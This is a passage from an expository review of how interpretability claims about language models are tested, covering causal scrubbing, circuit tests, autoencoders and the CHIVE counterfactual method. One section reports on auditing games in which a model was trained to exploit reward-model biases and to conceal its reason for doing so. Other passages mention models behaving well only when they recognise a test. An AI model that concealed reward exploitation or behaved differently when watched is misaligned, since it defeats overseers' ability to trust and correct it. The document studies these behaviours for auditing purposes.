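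Generating another 1,000 pairs from the same ten templates would hardly help. The researcher needs more templates, or sentences from real reviews by different writers. If that isn't possible, the researcher can resample whole templates when estimating the uncertainty, and should report the result for each template.

### Claims about what happens inside a model

Testing on new sentences can't show whether a model uses information or merely contains it, because an unused signal would appear on those sentences too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats confusing the two as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, since the researcher measures whether information is readable and then reports that the network computes with it.

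Zhou and colleagues' study of negation contains both kinds of evidence. They trained a probe to tell each negated prompt from its positive version, using the activations at the end of the phrase that "not" applies to. By the fourth layer, the probe was almost perfectly accurate on prompts it hadn't been trained on. So information about "not" has reached that position, but it might not affect the answer.

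To find out which parts of Llama 3.1 8B affect the answer, the researchers restricted attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time, letting the last word of the prompt attend only to itself and the start of the text. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they did this around layer 14, rose around layer 17, and hardly changed in much later layers. The drop suggests that the layers around 14 carry information about the negation, since blocking attention there should otherwise have made little difference. The late layers serve as a control, showing that blocking attention doesn't damage the answers in every layer.

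This locates part of the process but doesn't explain it. Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might build a representation of the alternative, so that "not gas" leads to "solid", or it might start with every candidate answer and suppress those related to gas. They looked at which words the attention output in layers 10 to 18 made more or less likely, and used another language model to judge whether these words were relevant. By this measure, over 80% of examples had a word related to the alternative among the top ten promoted words in at least one layer, while just over 30% had suppressed words related to the original concept. They conclude that the model does both but relies more on building the alternative.

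The gap is large, but the comparison isn't quite even. Each example has 90 chances to produce a match, ten words at each of nine layers, and "not in Asia" covers far more words than "in Asia". Scoring the same word lists against unrelated prompts would show how many matches to expect by chance.

Interventions can also miss a component that matters. Switching off an attention head does not change the model's output if another head takes over its job. Researchers have seen such backup behaviour in several models, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

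### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a model usually consists of several linked claims, and testing them one at a time can miss errors in how they fit together. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test the whole explanation at once. The researcher draws a diagram of the steps the model supposedly carries out and states which part of the model performs each one. A computer then swaps activations between inputs in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

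Suppose that a small network receives three numbers, and that someone thinks it answers "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. Under this hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C does nothing relevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation should mean the same thing for both inputs. Replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should therefore leave the answer unchanged. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing starts at the output and works backwards, making such swaps at every step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that it intervenes on every connection in the network.

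The score is the share of the model's performance that remains after scrubbing. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed model does as well as the original, and 0% means that it does no better than if the answers had been shuffled. Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The basic claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two further claims described where those heads get their information. The scrubbed model kept 88% of the performance when the basic claim was combined with one of these, and 84% when it was combined with the other. With both, the score fell to 72%, because a more detailed explanation permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail.

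In a second case, a two-layer model continued repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The standard explanation is that an attention head finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. A simple version of this explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. After the team allowed the head to compare three words in a row and made other changes, the revised version recovered 86%. The team made each revision in response to an earlier score, so a final test of such an explanation should use text that wasn't used to revise it.

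Passing a causal scrubbing test doesn't prove an explanation right. Two features that always occur together in the data permit the same swaps, so the method can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A vague explanation may also score well because it permits few swaps. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to artificial problems with known solutions. Correct explanations passed, but so did some wrong ones, because the swaps improved the results on some inputs and worsened them on others, so the average didn't change.

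*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) deals with a similar weakness of averages. It sorts inputs by whether an intervention has the predicted effect, and finds groups on which a proposed explanation works almost perfectly even though its score across all inputs is lower. This can show a researcher where an explanation holds. But because the results were used to define the group, the researcher needs to test the explanation on new inputs of the same kind to confirm that it holds there.

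Causal scrubbing also compares only the final outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a valid explanation should match the model at each intermediate step as well as in its final output, and sets four conditions. Two require the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's, one for each step alone and one for all the steps up to that point. The other two require the final answer to stay the same when those parts of the model are replaced with the explanation's version. The researcher counts violations on test data and calculates a confidence interval for the error rate, as for any other proportion.

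The cumulative conditions matter because small errors add up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 60% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues applied their conditions to small transformers, including one that solves logic puzzles with five variables. Writing out every step of a large language model this way would be far harder.

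Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who proposed causal scrubbing, later commented that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability work within months. He thought that few people adopted the method because it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter on the post pointed to later successes, including an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, which held up well. These views are compatible, since the successes concern very small models.

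### Testing whether a circuit deserves the name

Researchers often explain how a language model performs a task by proposing a circuit with specific components and connections. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five statistical tests for such explanations and applied them to six published circuits.

Two of the circuits were artificial. A program had written them into the networks, so the correct circuit was known and should pass the tests. The other four came from trained models, two of them from GPT-2 small. One of these finds the indirect object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The remaining two came from much smaller models. The induction circuit continues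 repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to replace the connections outside it. Shi and colleagues mostly used activations from an altered input, such as the same sentence about the war with the year changed from 1973 to 1901. This keeps the activations realistic but removes the information the task depends on.

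| Test | What a good circuit should do | Circuits from trained models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beat the full model about as often as it loses | None |
| Independence | Leave behind, when removed, a model whose scores are unrelated to the original's | Induction |
| Minimality | Contain no unnecessary connections | Induction and, according to the main results, docstring |
| Sufficiency | Imitate the model better than at least 90% of random circuits | All four, though against random circuits of different sizes |
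| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than a random circuit of the same size | All four or three, depending on the random circuits |

The artificial circuits passed the first three tests, the strict ones. To pass the equivalence test, a circuit had to beat the full model on roughly 40 to 60% of inputs. The indirect-object circuit did so on 24% and the other three on 3 to 10%, so all four usually did worse than the full models.

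To judge whether a connection was unnecessary, Shi and colleagues compared the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a connection they had added at random. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed, repeating this at least 1,000 times. They tested each of the circuit's m connections at the Bonferroni-corrected significance level of 0.05/m. A significant result counts against the circuit, so the correction makes the test more lenient towards it. Even so, the greater-than circuit, which completes the years, could lose about half its connections without imitating the model any less well, and the indirect-object circuit could lose about a fifth. The results for the docstring circuit are inconsistent. Shi and colleagues count it as minimal in the main text but report in the appendix that fewer than half of its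 connections clearly matter.

The sufficiency test compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, each made of paths from the model's input to its output. A circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of such circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits passed against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the two circuits from smaller models passed against random circuits containing 30%.

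A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no problem, so passing is easier with a small dataset. The induction circuit passed the independence test on data from only 40 passages, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The failures are therefore more informative than the passes. The four circuits are much better than random parts of the model but fall well short of what the word "circuit" suggests.

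### Later tests of circuits

Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit, a popular kind of evidence, is not enough to judge it. For both circuits in GPT-2 small, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. They traced this to the altered inputs, since the effect disappeared when they set the removed activations to zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) supports their conclusion with circuits for answering individual questions. The circuits found by different methods differed clearly in how well they reproduced the model's answers, but removing any of them left the rest of the model with a uniformly low score. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, that score was about 0.1 to 0.2, the same as for random circuits. Removing part of almost any working process will break it, so the damage does little to distinguish a good circuit from a poor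 one.

Comparisons with random circuits have since become part of ordinary studies. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen 3 4B. At the size where the discovered circuits first reproduced 85% of the models' performance, they were 86 to 94 percentage points ahead of random ones. The gap is large, but these random circuits consist of connections sampled one by one, which may not join up. Shi and colleagues' random paths are a harder standard. The study also repeated the search with three different samples of examples and found largely the same connections each time, with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical.

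Such agreement shows that the search is stable, but not that the circuit is the only one that would work. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single task, copying a word that had appeared earlier in a sequence. They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, and repeated each search three times. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, which would naturally have suggested that the models have separate mechanisms for them.

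To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on words from the other bands. The connections found only for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band produced different circuits that did the same job. A researcher who extracted one circuit for each band and compared their diagrams would have wrongly reported that the model handles the bands differently.

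The result also depended on how they measured performance. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and hid the problem. A plan for testing a circuit therefore has to specify which connections will stay in place.

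Bayat Makou and colleagues reported finding no difference, so they had to show that their tests could have detected one. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. Their procedure detected the difference. They also calculated that, in the Pythia models, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own band, depending on the model. The tests could have missed smaller differences, or differences inside a component rather than in the connections between components.

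## Tools that propose hypotheses about large language models

Even a good test is useful only if someone thinks of the right hypothesis to test. Since 2025, researchers have built tools that search a model's behaviour or activations and propose hypotheses in words, without anyone browsing the data. These tools cover far more material than a person can read, but they also produce far more hypotheses, most of which nobody has tested.

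### Finding where two models differ

BehaviorBox (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) is designed to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word of a large corpus as 770 numbers. Of these, 768 come from a third model and describe the word in its context, and the other two are the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. A sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features is then used to find groups of words with similar contexts and similar gaps between the two models' probabilities. To keep the 768 numbers from outweighing the two probabilities, Tjuatja and Neubig scaled up the probabilities until they made up 70% of the input's size.

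For each feature, the tool collects up to 50 words with the highest activations. It keeps the feature only if the typical gap between the two models' probabilities is more than 0.1, or if one is typically more than 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each group of words and checks the label in a second round. The researchers corrected or threw out the labels that still didn't fit.

The tool compared language models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect. Models trained for chat did worse than their base versions on the corpus as a whole but better on some kinds of dialogue. The tool also found differences between models with nearly the same average score, such as how well they predicted particular kinds of formatting.

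Tjuatja and Neubig call this "hypothesis discovery" and suggest following it up with tools such as Errudite and CheckList. They are right to suggest a follow-up. A word can enter a group partly because one model gave it a much higher probability than the other did, so the gap between the models within the group will tend to exaggerate the real gap. One group, for example, consists of the word "were" in phrases like "if you were". To test it, researchers could collect new sentences containing that phrase, regardless of which model does better on them, and compare the two models there. Tjuatja and Neubig mainly judged the groups by reading them.

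### Screening thousands of features

Another approach treats every feature of a sparse autoencoder as a hypothesis and tests all of them. Carlson developed this approach for economics, where researchers often collect free-text answers in surveys and experiments, in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025). A language model with a sparse autoencoder converts each answer into about 10,000 yes-or-no entries, one per feature. If only half the participants received some information before answering, researchers can compare how often each feature occurs in the two groups.

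Testing 10,000 features at the 5% level would produce about 500 false discoveries if the information had no effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would limit the expected share of false discoveries. Carlson instead limits the chance of making k or more of them, where the researcher chooses k. A crude way to do this is to accept only p-values up to

k × 0.05 / 10,000.

The expected number of false discoveries is then at most k × 0.05, so the chance of making k or more is at most 5%. With k = 10 the limit is 0.00005, ten times the Bonferroni limit. Carlson's own procedure resamples the data to account for features that occur together, which lets it detect more real effects.

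A language model describes features only after they pass the tests, and the program then scores the descriptions on held-out texts. Because the autoencoder fixes the number of hypotheses in advance, researchers can correct for multiple testing without counting the ideas they tried. The descriptions remain the weak point, because readers rely on a phrase such as "mentions of politics" to know what feature 2 represents. Carlson warns that ready-made descriptions usually fit poorly on a new kind of text. The same procedure could compare a language model's answers with and without a change to its instructions, although Carlson applied it only to economic data.

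### Agents that revise their own descriptions

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use language models both to find features and to describe them. A user asks for features related to, say, Spanish. One agent compares activations across groups of prompts, corrects for the number of features, and drops differences that are statistically significant but tiny. A language model then screens the remaining candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

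A second agent takes one feature and a first description of it. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, runs them, and revises the description where its predictions failed. One feature was first described as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent's tests showed that informal French activated it. For another feature, a description about code and equations and one about medical research did about equally well, so the agent reported both.

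After up to four rounds, a revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the revisions, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence that revision helps than they seem, because each original description competed against as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on prompts the agent had not used. The French example is better evidence because the revision corrected a specific mistake.

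### Describing activations in words

A sparse autoencoder can report only the features it has learned. A natural-language autoencoder writes free text instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one for several of Anthropic's Claude models. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations at one position in a text, h, and writes a description, z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error

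‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. A score of 0 means that the attempts are no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 means that they are perfect. The trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula does not require a description to be true or even readable. To encourage readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model would be attending to in a passage. Without this initial training, some early runs gradually began producing garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising.

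### Four debugging cases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to investigate several puzzling behaviours, including why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Retraining the model without them would test the explanation directly.

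In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, because it showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original question.

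The third case is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit, the word that ends the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

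Anthropic's researchers called the last behaviour answer thrashing. The model repeatedly worked out 24 but kept writing 48 as the answer. The proposed cause was that the model had memorised a wrong answer to the problem during training.

### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text itself. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several positions. They also confirm findings by other methods before trusting them fully. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found 64% of claims about themes to be true of the text, compared with 28% of claims about named things and 24%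 of claims about details.

Anyone can check those claims against the text. The interesting claims are about what the model was planning or suspecting, and nobody knows whether they are right more or less often than the ones the text can confirm.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder's statements are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, but started with false summaries that Claude was asked to write. This autoencoder scored 0.68, against 0.70 for one that started with normal summaries, although 99.3% of its statements were untrue of the text. The scores may be close partly because both versions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which contributes much of the reconstruction. Even with normal summaries, the share of true statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The model and the training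 set were small, and the Opus 4.6 version was much more truthful.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions help to tell a true account from a false one. The test used the reconstructor to compare each account with the real activations, which a human reader couldn't do. The reconstructor picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons, but picked it over a copy with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, the 95% interval for the second result runs from about 47% to 73%, so that result may be due to chance.

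That test treats the original description as true, which is doubtful for a model of this size. If the original claim was already false, the judge had no reason to prefer it. But a person using the tool also gets a fluent description with no sign of which parts are wrong.

### CHIVE's four steps

These tools would be easier to judge on behaviours with known causes. *Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and three colleagues, introduces CHIVE, a program that finds odd behaviours in ordinary use and searches for their causes by editing the prompt, without examining the model's internals.

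First, CHIVE samples. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. In one conversation, a user wanted an explanation of an animation script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min.

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma 3 27B described the range wrongly, as if "max" were its upper limit.

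Next, an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, since rarer behaviour is harder to measure. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a single response shows the behaviour. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so nobody can redefine the behaviour to suit a result.

The investigator then runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has another model answer the fixed question about each response. When it changed only the names of the two parameters, to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. If the names made no difference, a drop this large would happen about once in 100 billion tries, so trying 15 edits can't explain it. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused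 the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

Finally, a judge model reads the experiments and rates how well they support the proposed explanation, from 1 to 10. CHIVE averages five ratings and keeps investigations with an average of at least 8. Each investigation costs about two dollars.

The causes of a model's behaviour can be hard to guess. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. But Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as established, because many are probably incomplete. They rely only on whether a particular edit changed the behaviour.

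### Three tools against the transcript

These results can be used to test interpretability tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiment, reads a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator had chosen to test them.

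Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the predictors could edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have let them run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

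The score is the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the scores were:

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
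| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls. Another model tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

The tools did change the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed 16% of Opus's answers about effective edits and 10% of its answers about ineffective ones, mostly towards "no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on the ineffective ones.

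In one failure, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default removed the behaviour. But xqc is also a well-known streamer, and the descriptions at that word were about listing famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

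The tools' outputs usually included descriptions of both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 effective edits (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, so finding one should raise a 50% chance that an edit is effective to about 61%. Most of this information was already apparent from the transcript, and adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by only 0.001.

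### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their tool as a convenient way to generate hypotheses, which slower methods can then test, so a false description does little harm. CHIVE's main evaluation doesn't test this use, because it gives its predictors the hypothesis instead of having them generate one.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked at the four debugging cases. They described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked two older Claude models, ten times each, for their five best guesses at the cause. Another model judged whether a guess matched the published cause.

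| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess right | Opus 4.1: right within three | Opus 4.5: first guess right | Opus 4.5: right within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning the rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

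The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of samples for every case and model. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to come close to the cause of an unexpected behaviour. If so, the harder task is working out which guess is right.

The experiment is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they mentioned. The poetry case is weak evidence for either side because Anthropic researchers had already found such planning in an earlier model, so the tool didn't generate the idea, and the guessing models may have read about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they also suspected the cause of answer thrashing before they used the tool. That leaves two cases in which the tool may have supplied the hypothesis, which is too few to show whether tools are needed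 to generate hypotheses.

Choosing well between guesses matters more when they take more money or work to test. When an investigation costs two dollars, having twenty guesses about a prompt is not a problem. But testing twenty guesses about training data could require twenty searches through an enormous collection, so a tool that ranked the right guess near the top would save a lot of work.

CHIVE could also directly test how well a tool helps agents generate hypotheses. One group of agents would read only the transcript, another would also have a tool, and each would propose five causes. Running the edits would show which group had found more of the real causes.

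The same data can train a model to choose between hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of edits to its own prompts, and on new cases it did nearly as well as Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same kind of data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so Qwen had no visible advantage in predicting its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses CHIVE to write training questions for a newer model. It holds out 200 questions and removes every training question that shares a prompt with them, so the model can't pass by remembering the prompt.

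### Models trained to hide a behaviour

The best evidence for these tools comes from auditing games. Researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or goal, and an auditor tries to find it. In one game, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included an invented academic paper about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The target learned to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal the reason. To win, the auditor had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting errors in the scoring.

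Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent noticed the chocolate, read the descriptions of the activations, and found mentions of known biases in reward models. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on general text, so these mentions didn't come from that text, but the autoencoder began as a copy of the target model and may have inherited some knowledge of the invented paper.

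The tool still failed in most games. Its results depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on, and those from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. While preparing the rubric for judging wins, the researchers added a clause that gives credit for evidence from inside the model. They had good reason to add it, but it favours agents that can look inside the model. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the invented paper, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

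Karvonen and colleagues explain convincingly why tools do better in these games than on ordinary behaviour. Narrow training leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has a secret word, the auditor can look at which concepts are active as the model starts to answer and pick one that doesn't appear in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause is in the prompt among hundreds of other words, so a tool that lists the prompt's contents doesn't single it out.

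The language-switching case fits this explanation even though nobody planted the behaviour. "Russian" stood out in the descriptions because the user had written in English, and faulty training data turned out to be the cause of the switching. Something in a tool's output is therefore a better lead if it doesn't already appear in the text.

### Questions that prompt edits cannot settle

CHIVE covers only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt, which anyone could do without these tools. Karvonen and colleagues present the evaluation as a stand-in for harder cases. They also note that most of the behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and that all three tools read activations, so the result doesn't cover methods that trace a model's circuits. They add that some edits may have effects nobody could predict, so a perfect score may be impossible.

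Anthropic uses these tools before releasing a model, often to investigate what the model recognised but didn't say. Claims about what a model recognised tend to imply something about causes. For example, "The model saw its shortcut as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut if it had seen it as illegitimate. In Anthropic's post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues write that causal claims based on tool outputs should count only as "suggestive evidence". They add that most of these case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

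Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, replied to the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He called it a fair test and lowered his opinion of the tools, but he had never expected them to be most useful in the setting it tested. He has more hope for them on questions that researchers can't answer from behaviour alone. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it recognises that it is being tested, and it is hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone.

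Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of recognition by changing how much a scenario looked like a test. Their tool detected signs of it on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. It generally detected these signs less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is a proper test of the tool because the rates might not have changed. The result supports using the tool to compare scenarios, but the percentages mean little on their own. In one blackmail scenario, for example, the tool found less suspicion than the model expressed openly.

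A reader of the forum post asked whether the tools had suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones, and wondered whether many of the behaviours reflect patterns in training data, with little processing for a tool to detect. The changed answers point towards missed causes. When the natural-language autoencoder changed an answer on an effective edit, the new answer was "no effect" 82% of the time, as one would expect if the predictor had looked for the cause in the descriptions and not found it.

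In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues used activations to find something that readers of the transcript would probably not have guessed. They gave two models accounts of moral disputes, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and the other's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The second model acknowledged the suggestion in as few as 4 of 500 responses.

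Im and colleagues looked for where a suggestion in the prompt had its effect by keeping each response fixed and comparing the probability of every next word with and without the suggestion. They trained a small network to imitate the difference by adjusting the model's activations, then looked for the adjustments that mattered most. Many were at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, and at the words of the question. The researchers hypothesized that the suggestion had its effect at these positions, and tested this on the original model by copying the activations there from one version of the prompt to the other. The copied activations accounted for a substantial part of the suggestion's influence.

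Im and colleagues chose the suggestion themselves, so their method didn't have to discover what caused the change. It found where in the text the model carried the influence, which editing the prompt could not have shown.

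## When qualitative evidence is enough, and how to report it

Some findings don't need controls or planned tests. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, published in 1665, were convincing without a statistical test. Some findings about language models may be just as clear, but many that look clear are not.

### The case for looking

Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn (2024) defend qualitative evidence (pictures, examples and descriptions rather than measured quantities) in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that new sciences usually begin with such evidence. For example, someone had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Interpretability is still at that stage, since researchers disagree about whether "features" are the right way to divide up a model. Comparing two hypotheses with a single number works well if one of them is probably right, but in a new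 science the right hypothesis may not have been thought of yet. A physicist in the 1800s comparing explanations of the Sun's energy would not have considered nuclear physics.

Quantitative results can also leave out what matters. Olah and Jermyn mention Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. On a graph, one is a loose cloud around a line and another is a smooth curve. In a young field, a metric may also fail to measure what researchers think it does, however carefully they calculate it.

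The essay's own example comes from training sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the details. A penalty on each feature's activation, x, keeps most features at zero. The usual penalty grows in proportion to x, so it also shrinks activations that ought to be large. The team tried this penalty instead:

(A/B) tanh(Bx).

This penalty is about Ax for small x, the same as the usual penalty, but it levels off at A/B, so a very strong activation is penalized hardly more than a moderately strong one. The new autoencoders did better, often by a large margin, on the two standard measures: how few features are active and how well the language model works with the rewritten activations. But when the researchers read the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active too often, some more than 10% of the time, and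 couldn't fix it.

In this case, the researchers caught an error by inspection that the metrics had missed, but they then found its cause by counting how often features were active. Their verdict was also narrower than it seemed, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a redesigned autoencoder that uses a tanh penalty again.

Olah and Jermyn tell real patterns from imagined ones by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern that is too detailed to be noise and could only have come from the object under study. The cells Hooke saw under his microscope qualify because a flaw in the lens would not produce them. Such a finding holds up even if it is hand-picked, so it doesn't matter how many dull objects Hooke looked at first.

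Noise is the easier of the two to rule out. Nearly every display of a language model combines the model with a text, and text has structure of its own, so a pattern in the display may come from the text. In BERT, even the top sentences for random directions had clear patterns. Olah and Jermyn give a similar warning about salience maps for images, which can look striking mainly because the original image does. One of their essay's better examples is a picture of the connections between curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier, which shows the network's weights without any input, so the pattern can't have come from a photograph.

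The historical examples are hand-picked too. Hooke's cells are famous because they turned out to be real. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* how a field of research grew up around "N-rays" after the discovery of X-rays, until other scientists debunked them. Much of the evidence for N-rays came from observers who reported seeing a faint light get brighter. Olah and Jermyn agree that people can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research.

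### The case for claims that can fail

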